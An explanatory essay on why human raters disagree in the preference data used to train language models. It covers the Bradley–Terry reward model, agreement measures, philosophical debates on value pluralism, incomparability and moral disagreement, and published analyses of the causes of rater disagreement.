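# Whether Disagreement in Human Preference Data Reflects Lasting Differences in Values

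## What is preference data, and why does it matter why raters disagree?

Preference data records which of two or more AI model answers a person judged better, or how people scored single answers. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks where nobody can write down a test of success, such as giving tactful advice or telling a good story. The people who supply the judgments, most of them paid, are called raters, and they often disagree. In several well-known datasets, two raters looking at the same pair of answers choose differently about a quarter of the time, and on some tasks more often.

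Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what people value that would remain even if they knew the facts, understood the task and thought it through. Some may come from tired raters, vague instructions or opinions that raters formed only when asked. The sensible response depends on the cause, but the records look the same in either case.

### From a choice to a trained model

Preference data is mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a learned prediction of what people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became the template. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to users' requests (prompts), and its researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those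 answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored more highly, with a penalty for answering too differently from how it had at the start of this step.

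RLHF is now only one part of this late stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data still governs style and the "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", where one would expect people to differ.

Collection has also become more elaborate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset released by the chipmaker NVIDIA that drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers. Each rater chose one of six grades, ranging from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", or declared neither answer valid. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two.

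### The Bradley–Terry formula and a 75 to 25 split

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that statisticians first used for ranking competitors in sport. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability, since it depends only on the difference. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

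Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 75 choose A. The best-fitting probability is 0.75, and solving the formula for the score difference gives ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The result is the same whether every rater would pick A three times in four, or three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Raters have a settled disagreement only in the second case, where a quarter of them would object to A every time.

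The formula is compatible with both readings. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each rater always judges the same way and that the randomness comes from which rater is drawn. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness comes from the comparison instead.

More data of the same kind does not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous one-off choices between two options determine only the average direction of preference. Such choices don't show how much of the split persists within individuals, or how many raters had no preference and picked an answer because they had to. The same 75 to 25 split could therefore come from a third population, in which half the raters always pick A and the other half have no preference and effectively toss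 a coin.

What separates the three is asking the same rater again. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent given that rater's stable leanings. Applying their model to the example gives these figures:

| Population | Share choosing A | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A three times in four | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
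| Three quarters always pick A, one quarter always B | 75% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Half always pick A, half toss a coin | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

The gap between the last two columns measures the persistent part of the disagreement. Most preference datasets can't be used to compute it, because they never put the same question to the same person twice. Many don't even show how raters split on a question. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons, to save money, so the reward model had to infer from similar prompts how others might have chosen. Rankings carry more information than single choices. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify the mix of rater types in a population. But the usual training procedure breaks each ranking into pairs (a ranking of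 nine answers yields 36) and scores every pair separately.

Disagreement can also persist without reflecting a difference in values. A rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every day will answer consistently, and Saravanan and colleagues expressly decline to treat all persistent disagreement as a meaningful difference of outlook. Asking raters the same question repeatedly can rule out wavering, but it cannot show that the remaining disagreement reflects values or that it would survive reflection.

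Training can turn a modest score gap between two answers into a model that almost always gives the higher-scoring one. If β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy under the standard objective multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). With a gap of ln 3, equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the odds become 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted can grow in later training. This outcome may be harmless for the wavering population, but for the divided one, it means the model almost never gives an answer that a quarter of the people firmly prefer.

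### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same judgment. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who supplied their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported 72% agreement among the raters in its training data, who judged summaries of text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its raters, which the paper calls poor.

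Raw percentages flatter the raters, since two people choosing at random between two answers already agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, defines as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which researchers agreed only about 60% of the time, but on a choice among four answers, where chance gives 25%. Their kappa comes out at about 0.47, so the two groups agreed about equally well.

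Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Two raters who each call 90% of answers harmless will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. For graded scales, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha can be used when many raters have each judged different items.

Recent datasets report much higher agreement. Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, started with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness, which rose to 0.706 after at least two rounds of human review. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. They reached it partly through stricter recruitment and partly by keeping only the three closest judgments per item, then dropping any item on which even those three were far apart. They dropped these items because they believed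 the task was "overly subjective" or raters had missed something important. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement after filtering, which removed both mistakes and the subjective items where one would first look for differences in values.

An agreement figure, corrected or not, doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. A rate of about 73% could come from a dataset in which every pair splits the raters 84 to 16, or from one in which raters are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

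### What might lie behind a disagreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move her frail father into a care home against his wishes. One answer supports the father's right to decide, the other puts his safety first, and raters disagree about which is better. At least eight things could explain a given rater's choice.

The rater may have made a mistake, such as skimming the longer answer or clicking the wrong button. Or the task may have been unclear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so raters who seem to disagree are answering different questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 66.5% on which was safer, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall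 preference. The instructions may not have explained how to combine the two criteria. It is just as possible that the raters differed in how much they cared about help and harm, and the percentages are consistent with both explanations.

Raters may also disagree because their tastes differ. A rater may like short answers or dislike a chatty tone, and may still do so however long they think about it, even though nothing morally important depends on it.

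Some raters have no opinion and choose only because the form requires a choice. Survey researchers call the result a non-attitude. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the spread of answers in opinion surveys shifts dramatically once "I don't know" becomes an option. A constructed preference is a view the rater forms when asked, based on whatever considerations are salient at that moment. For example, people choose differently when a doctor cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Similarly, a rater who has just read about neglect in care homes might side with the father on Monday and with the worried daughter on Thursday, and have a real reason each time.

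Raters may also disagree because they hold different factual beliefs. One thinks that old people living alone often die of falls, and another thinks that they decline faster in institutions, but both want the father to live long and well. They disagree about the facts, although they appear to disagree about how much freedom and safety matter.

The remaining disagreements are about values, and reflection would remove some of them. A rater may put safety above freedom, then change her mind when she notices that she would never accept the same reasoning about her own life. A value difference is lasting if it would remain after reflection, as when two people know the facts, understand the task, and have thought about cases like their own, but still disagree about whether the father's freedom matters more than his safety.

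Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences, which include both values and tastes. A response can therefore pass every consistency test they propose and still express a liking for bullet points, or a moral view that the rater would give up after an hour's thought.

Each explanation for disagreement calls for a different fix. Careless mistakes average out if more people judge each item, and better instructions fix unclear tasks. Raters without an opinion need a way to abstain, and raters with mistaken beliefs need information. None of these fixes resolves a lasting difference in values. In that case, developers must either let the model answer different people differently or decide whose view prevails, and they should be able to defend that decision to the people who disagree with it.

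### From noise to information

For most of the history of machine learning, researchers assumed that raters disagreed for benign reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that brought the method to modern neural networks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. Their model assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, so it never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence. That assumption was reasonable for judging which of two stick figures came closer to a backflip. Researchers then applied the same mathematics to open-ended conversation, where it is much harder to assume that raters have the same goal in mind.

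*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an older practice of collecting several labels per item, merging them into one label treated as the truth, and blaming disagreement on confusing tasks or poor raters. It contrasts this with a "perspectivist" movement that treats variation among raters as information. One of its arguments is that a rater far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may also be the only one who belongs to the community under discussion and understands the remark. The paper adds that even researchers in the new movement mostly still test their models against majority labels.

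Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue for preserving such variation as an end in itself (the German word of the title), because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their argument depends on defining "human label variation" as legitimate disagreement, as distinct from error, and they concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose using the type of task to separate noise from signal. They treat disagreement over how often a name occurs in a document as noise, and disagreement over whether a sentence is sexist as signal because it draws on people's experiences and beliefs, though they expect some noise there as well.

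Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often have unformed opinions on abstract, unfamiliar and value-laden questions, and make up their judgments on the spot. Raters are therefore most likely to lack a settled view on the same items where their disagreement looks most like a clash of values.

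## What would make a disagreement one of values?

When raters split over a moral question, it is tempting to put the split down to "value pluralism". Writers use that phrase for at least four claims:

- People differ in what they value.
- There are several basic values, which do not reduce to a single one.
- Some goods have no ranking against each other: neither is better, yet they are not equally good.
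- Moral truth is relative to a group, so the same act can be wrong in one society and permissible in another.

Of the four claims, only the claim that people differ is about disagreement between raters, and each can be true without the others. Work on AI often confuses them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), for example, describes "value monism" as the assumption that all humans share one set of preferences, which a single reward model can capture. In philosophy, monism is the view that there is only one ultimate value, and people who accept it may want different things. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) moves from the fact that social groups understand fairness differently to Isaiah Berlin's thesis that fundamental values sometimes cannot be reconciled.

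### Several basic values

Berlin's thesis was mainly about conflicts between values rather than between people. In a passage reprinted as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, he wrote that we face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", where achieving some means sacrificing others. A person who cares about both ends faces that choice even when no one disagrees with them. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, denied that right acts share some general character that makes them right. He thought we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and showing gratitude, and that nothing more basic unites them. Bernard Williams added an argument from regret. If there were only one value, choosing more of it over less would leave nothing to regret, but people who have chosen rightly often have good reason to regret what they gave up.

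The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that almost everyone, including monists, accepts that many different things are valuable. Monists and pluralists disagree about whether those things are valuable for one underlying reason. A utilitarian who thinks only happiness matters in the end can still praise honesty and friendship as means to happiness. A rater who cites both honesty and kindness in explaining a choice could therefore be a monist or a pluralist.

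Monists can also disagree about cases. On the daughter's question about her father and the care home, two raters who both believe that only happiness matters may choose opposite answers because they disagree about where he would be happier. Two pluralists who both count freedom and safety as basic values may choose the same answer because they both give the father's freedom more weight here. So a split among raters is no evidence that there are several basic values, and raters may agree even if there are several.

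Pluralists need not be relativists. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, notes that pluralists, unlike relativists, hold that there are rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A relativist may even find less real disagreement than other people do. On the crudest version of relativism, someone who calls meat-eating wrong is only reporting her own disapproval, so she doesn't contradict a friend who calls it permissible, and both can be right. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends "divergentism", which accepts that some moral disagreements would never go away but still rejects relativism. A lasting difference between raters therefore leaves open whether one side is mistaken.

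### The small-improvement argument

The claim that some goods can't be ranked against each other matters more for preference data, since raters usually have to rank the answers anyway. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable or incomparable, and Joseph Raz used the two words interchangeably. He gave the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would still not clearly be better than the musical one.

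The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* makes this argument in general terms, and it applies equally well to two chatbot answers. Suppose a user asks whether her first novel is ready to send to literary agents. The frank answer says that the opening chapters drag and that most agents would stop reading. The kind answer focuses on what works and suggests a few more months of revision. A rater who cares about both honesty and encouragement reads them carefully.

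1. The rater judges that neither answer is better than the other.
2. Someone improves the frank answer slightly, by adding an example of how to shorten a scene. The rater judges the improved version better than the original.
3. The rater still does not judge the improved frank answer better than the kind one.
4. If the original frank answer and the kind answer had been equally good, anything better than one would have been better than the other, and the improved version would have beaten the kind answer. It did not, so they were not equally good.

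The two answers are then incomparable in Raz's sense. If they were equally good, a small improvement to either would easily settle the choice, but here it wouldn't.

Now suppose 100 raters with exactly these values must pick a winner from every pair. Say that 95 choose the improved frank answer over the original, and that they split 50 to 50 whenever the kind answer is in the pair. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these results, because the two even splits require all three answers to have the same score, while the 95 to 5 split requires a gap of ln 19, or about 2.9, between the two frank ones. With equal numbers of each comparison, the reward model's best-fitting scores place the kind answer halfway between the two frank ones, a ranking that none of the raters holds. These scores predict that 66% of raters would choose the kind answer over the original frank one, and that the same share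 would choose the improved frank answer over the kind one.

A population with a real division would produce the same figures as one made up of torn raters. If half the raters firmly want frankness and half firmly want kindness, a small improvement to one answer changes neither group's choice. The figures would differ only if raters could say that neither answer is better, because torn raters would use that option and divided raters would not. Asking the same rater twice is less reliable. It identifies torn raters who pick at random, but it misses some who settle hard cases by habit, such as by always taking the kinder answer, because their choices will be consistent.

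In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) formally modeled people who each judge by several priorities that can conflict. They distinguish conflict, as in choosing between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers, from indifference, as in choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. In both cases the person may have no decisive answer, which Bradley–Terry treats as noise around a score difference. In their simulations, forcing a choice led to large errors on some measures and modest ones on others, depending on how people settled their indecision. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they wanted. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise objects that people generally can't answer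 "incomparable" when giving preference data.

In Flanigan and Si's model, people with the same values can also disagree when neither is torn between priorities. Some priorities concern how a system behaves across many cases. A single comparison can't capture these, so raters may make different guesses about the system's behavior in other cases. Suppose two raters both want a chatbot to treat politicians of all parties alike, and they must judge a joke about a left-wing senator. One approves, assuming the chatbot would joke about a right-wing senator too. The other objects, assuming it would refuse.

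### Is anything really incomparable?

Some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument because they think one option is always better, or the two are exactly equal, and we just can't tell. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, responds with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would have remained hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. This response relies on intuition, and these philosophers could say that the student still didn't know how much each consideration was worth.

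Others appeal to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the frank answer is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument gives no way to distinguish such vagueness from incomparability. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, challenges step 4, which assumes that "better" and "equally good" carry over from one pair to the next (transitivity). Someone who is surer that any two options must be ranked or equal than that transitivity holds could give up transitivity instead.

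Incomparability also raises a puzzle about risk. Suppose two gambles depend on the same coin toss. The first gives an improved frank answer on heads and an improved kind answer on tails. The second gives the original kind answer on heads and the original frank answer on tails. The first gamble looks better because it is certain to give an improved answer. Yet however the coin lands, its answer is not better than the second gamble's. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses a related puzzle to argue that outcomes are always comparable.

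Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks the options can still be compared, because they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are on a par in creativity because neither was more creative and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor can be compared with Mozart, and it seems implausible that a small difference in talent could make comparison impossible, so she concludes that Michelangelo can be compared with Mozart too.

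Which of these accounts is right matters little for preference data, because raters with the same values can disagree under any of them. If one answer is better and nobody can tell which, they will guess differently. If "better" is vague, they will draw the line in different places. If the answers are on a par, Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis implies that preferring either is rationally permissible, so two raters could hold opposite preferences for years without departing from the values they share. This is a reason not to treat every settled preference as a difference in values. A rater who thinks the other choice was just as reasonable has much less to object to than one who thinks it was wrong.

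### Fundamental disagreement

Philosophers developed a stricter test for whether a disagreement is fundamentally about values while debating moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths that people can discover. If that view is right, one might expect informed and careful people to come to agree, so persistent disagreement looks like evidence against it. Realists reply that most moral disagreement comes from defects in the people or their circumstances, and that only disagreement that would remain without those defects threatens their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreement "radical", and Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, calls it "fundamental".

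Realists have proposed several ways to explain a disagreement away. People may be applying the same principle in different circumstances, as when two societies both permit killing only in extreme need but one lives much closer to starvation. They may hold different factual beliefs, for example about whether the death penalty deters murder. Self-interest may drive the disagreement, as in some disputes over taxes. Or one side may be prejudiced, confused or irrational, or may not have thought enough about the question. The realist Richard Boyd conjectured that agreement on non-moral facts would by itself remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticizes this popular appeal to factual ignorance.

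The philosopher Richard Brandt knew that ordinary ethnographies rarely reported whether a moral difference rested on different beliefs about the world, so he interviewed Hopi people in the American Southwest himself and published the results in 1954. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. "Nobody objects to this," one informant told him. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why Hopi and white American attitudes differed. His informants did not think that animals were insensitive to pain, and he found no belief that animals were rewarded after death for their suffering. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude".

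Michele Moody-Adams objected that acts and words get their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider can't be sure that the two groups are judging the same thing. Perhaps what Brandt saw as cruelty to a pet was a different act in the context of Hopi life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* replies that careful interviews can settle a good deal about meaning, and that if they couldn't, realists would have no evidence of agreement across cultures either. That reply seems right, but it defends the method and not Brandt's finding. Brandt ruled out the explanations he thought of, but silence about the birds might also mean that few Hopi adults had ever considered the question.

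John Doris and Alexandra Plakias took their main example from research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans in the South and North. Nisbett and Cohen argued that much of the South has a "culture of honor", in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary. In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. The researchers also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a crime. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but no different towards the thief.

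Doris and Plakias argued that the usual explanations fail here. Northerners and southerners agree on what counts as an insult. The southern employers had nothing to gain by being kind to a stranger, and nothing suggests that they reasoned worse than northern ones. The contrast with the car thief makes it unlikely that southern employers were just more forgiving in general.

A defender of realism can explain the difference by local facts. Nisbett and Cohen traced the honor code to herders from remote parts of Britain, who had no police and whose animals were easy to steal. A reputation for violent revenge protected a family's living, and a northern farmer might have endorsed the same conduct in those conditions. This explains how the difference began, but not why it persists now that herding has largely disappeared and the South has police. A stronger reply is that an insult means something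 different in each region today. If neighbours will despise a man who ignores one, then ignoring it harms his standing more in the South than in the North, and people who agree about how much standing in the community matters may judge his violence differently. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* questions the explanation based on deterring theft, and treats honor as a system for regulating contests over prestige. On that account the two cultures differ more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen supposed, though the essay takes the lasting appeal of honor as a sign that there are several real values, not that there are no moral truths.

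The evidence about what people would think after reflection is also weaker. Nisbett and Cohen had an assistant bump into students and insult them, and found that the stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in southerners and about 35% in northerners. This is good evidence that the two groups react differently, but not that their considered judgments differ. Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questioned whether the other findings show disagreement about when violence is permissible rather than greater readiness to forgive it. Fitzpatrick's objection, which applies to nearly all such studies, is that most everyday moral judgments are quick intuitions absorbed from the people around us. A difference between people who have never examined their intuitions is therefore weak evidence that they would still differ if they did.

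Fraser and Hauser preferred a different case, from a 2010 study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser. It found that rural Mayan people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, whereas urban Mayans living nearby and Western internet users did. This example is more convincing because the groups differ on a general distinction, not just in how strongly they condemn one kind of act. But nobody had asked these participants to reconsider their judgments either.

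### Shared values, different weights

Doris and his colleagues also gave Chinese and American students a story about a town that will erupt in deadly ethnic riots unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, and Chinese students tended to say it was right. The groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause pain. Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about his liberty too. Both groups apparently valued individual liberty and social harmony but disagreed about how to trade them off.

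Some realists say that such a disagreement is not fundamental. *Defending Moral Realism from Empirical Evidence of Disagreement* (2013) argues that the cross-cultural evidence is compatible with a single set of true moral principles, each of which counts for something but can be outweighed. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects explaining disagreements away by saying that the two sides agree about values. Agreement about values doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell the daughter about her father. Raters who all value freedom and safety can still firmly object to each other's answer because they weigh the two differently. A lasting difference in weight should therefore count as a lasting value difference, even if it proves nothing about moral realism.

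Philosophers also don't agree on which defects must be removed before the test applies. Many regard strong emotion as a distortion, for instance, while others think emotion helps people notice what matters. The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical are premature until philosophers settle such questions. It is also unclear how much reflection is enough, including whether it must reach reflective equilibrium, where a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together.

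### Criteria for a lasting value difference

Even so, the arguments about incomparability and fundamental disagreement yield usable criteria. A disagreement between two raters is a lasting value difference if it meets all of these:

1. They are answering the same question. They understand the instructions and both answers in the same way, and they make the same assumptions about the user and about how the model behaves elsewhere.
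2. Each has a real preference. They would still choose if they could say that neither answer was better, and they would choose the same way on another day.
3. The disagreement does not depend on different factual beliefs. It would remain if both knew the relevant facts.
4. It does not come from self-interest, prejudice, fatigue or faulty reasoning.
5. It concerns something they hold important and not just a taste. One sign is that a rater would object to the model giving the rejected answer to other people, and not only to the rater.
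6. It would remain after both had thought about similar cases and understood the other's reasons.

Researchers can check much of this by asking raters more questions. The last criterion is harder to check because it concerns what people would think under conditions that few raters have experienced. Experiments in which people reflect or argue give only partial evidence, since a difference that remains after an hour of discussion might disappear after a month of it.

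The criteria apply to pairs of raters, so they may be met by only some of the raters on each side of a split. Suppose 75 of 100 raters choose the answer that defers to the father, and 25 choose the one that puts his safety first. Some of the 25 may have misread the question, some may think the father has dementia, and some may have found neither answer better. If the remaining ten know the facts and would still put his safety first on reflection, the lasting value difference is between them and those of the 75 who also know the facts and would still defer to him on reflection.

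## What are raters disagreeing about?

Until recently, outsiders could seldom see what raters disagreed about, because publishers of preference data usually released one label per pair of answers. Either only one rater had judged the pair, or the publisher had merged several judgments. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments behind two public datasets and read a sample of the disagreements to work out their causes.

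### Ten causes of disagreement

The first dataset, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair, calling one answer significantly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. In the second, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two answers in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also restored the pairs with the sharpest disagreements, which NVIDIA had removed from the main release.

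"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all the raters had only slight preferences or none. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Many of these disagreements were mild. Among 500 MultiPref pairs set aside for testing, 178 diverged, but only 74 of those had raters who significantly preferred opposite answers. Among 576 HelpSteer2 pairs, 147 diverged and 69 had significant preferences on both sides.

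The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. The causes fall into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 new pairs per dataset and agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

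| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Told to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | Asked whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift, one answer takes 356 words and the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | Two comparisons of regional hot pots, one a numbered list and the other under headings | 20% | 32% |
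| Style: aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that assume different background knowledge | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | Asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer rejects the idea and the other offers some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one answer calls it impossible to evaluate and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
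| Refusals: comply or refuse | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one answer refuses and the other helps | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two kinds of refusal | Asked why Latinos are privileged, two answers challenge the premise in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | Two answers recommend different algorithms for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

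Most of these causes have little to do with values. A rater who prefers a 53-word response about necklaces to a 356-word one is expressing a taste, and would hardly object if the model wrote at length for someone else. Preferences about headings and nonsense verse are also tastes. Disagreements about whether a model can do a sum are not about values either.

The other three kinds of refusal are the clearest candidates for a disagreement about values. Raters who disagree about the pet question may differ over how much an animal's suffering matters or whether a chatbot should judge its user. But they may also disagree about a fact, such as whether a list of milder punishments would lead to more cruelty or less. When both answers refuse, raters may disagree only about tone.

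Differences in values can also contribute to disagreements in the other categories. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, points out that causes interact, and that people from different groups may systematically interpret the same ambiguous text differently. If a daughter asks what she "should" do about her frail father, one rater may read this as a legal question and another as a moral one, partly because they care about different things.

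The two datasets differ most on refusals, probably because they contain different requests. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and its raters had instructions to flag unsafe content.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than rater error, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. This is a plausible reading of the answer pairs, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. For example, when one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious explanation for a split, but it may not have influenced the raters.

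Their error category is also narrow. It covers only mistakes in the answers, which some raters miss or consider less serious than others do. Researchers can't tell from the text whether a rater clicked the wrong button, skimmed or had no opinion.

*HelpSteer2* gives some reason to think missed mistakes matter more than the table suggests. In the published data, helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness scores but only 0.08 with the length of the answer. A rater who overlooks a factual mistake will therefore probably rate the answer as more helpful too. Length could still matter to individual raters, since those who like long answers and those who dislike them would cancel each other out.

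In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that raters skip text. They blurred the prompt and both answers so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 raters judged ten pairs each, with three raters for each of 1,000 pairs. Raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. They reread something in 54% of trials, and those who reread tended to agree more with others.

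Careless reading may therefore cause some disagreement, but the study doesn't show how much. Rereading may help people notice the same flaws, or careful people may both reread and agree more. Agreement was lower when reading times were long, which suggests that some disagreements arose because the choice was hard, not because raters rushed.

### When principles conflict

Even an attentive rater has to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Anthropic largely left this to raters' intuitions when it collected its early preference data, hoping that variety among raters would make up for less intensive checking. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares raters to judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. Unlike raters, judges must give reasons and can be overruled.

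One paper describes a hypothetical user who is tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumor as possible causes and tells the user to see a doctor at once. A second gives the same advice more gently, and a third says the user is surely healthy and needs rest. A rater may care about accuracy, referral to experts and sparing the user anxiety, and the best answer depends on which of these the rater puts first. Two raters can therefore accept all the same principles and still disagree about which answer is best.

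To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for chatbots. For each pair of answers in two safety datasets, they had the language model GPT-4o judge which answer followed each principle better, if either did. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
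- Conflict: different principles favor different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer.

Principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In those cases, the raters of Anthropic's harmlessness data tended to side with principles such as avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty, and against being helpful or protecting free speech. They didn't side with any one principle in every conflict, so they had no fixed order of priority.

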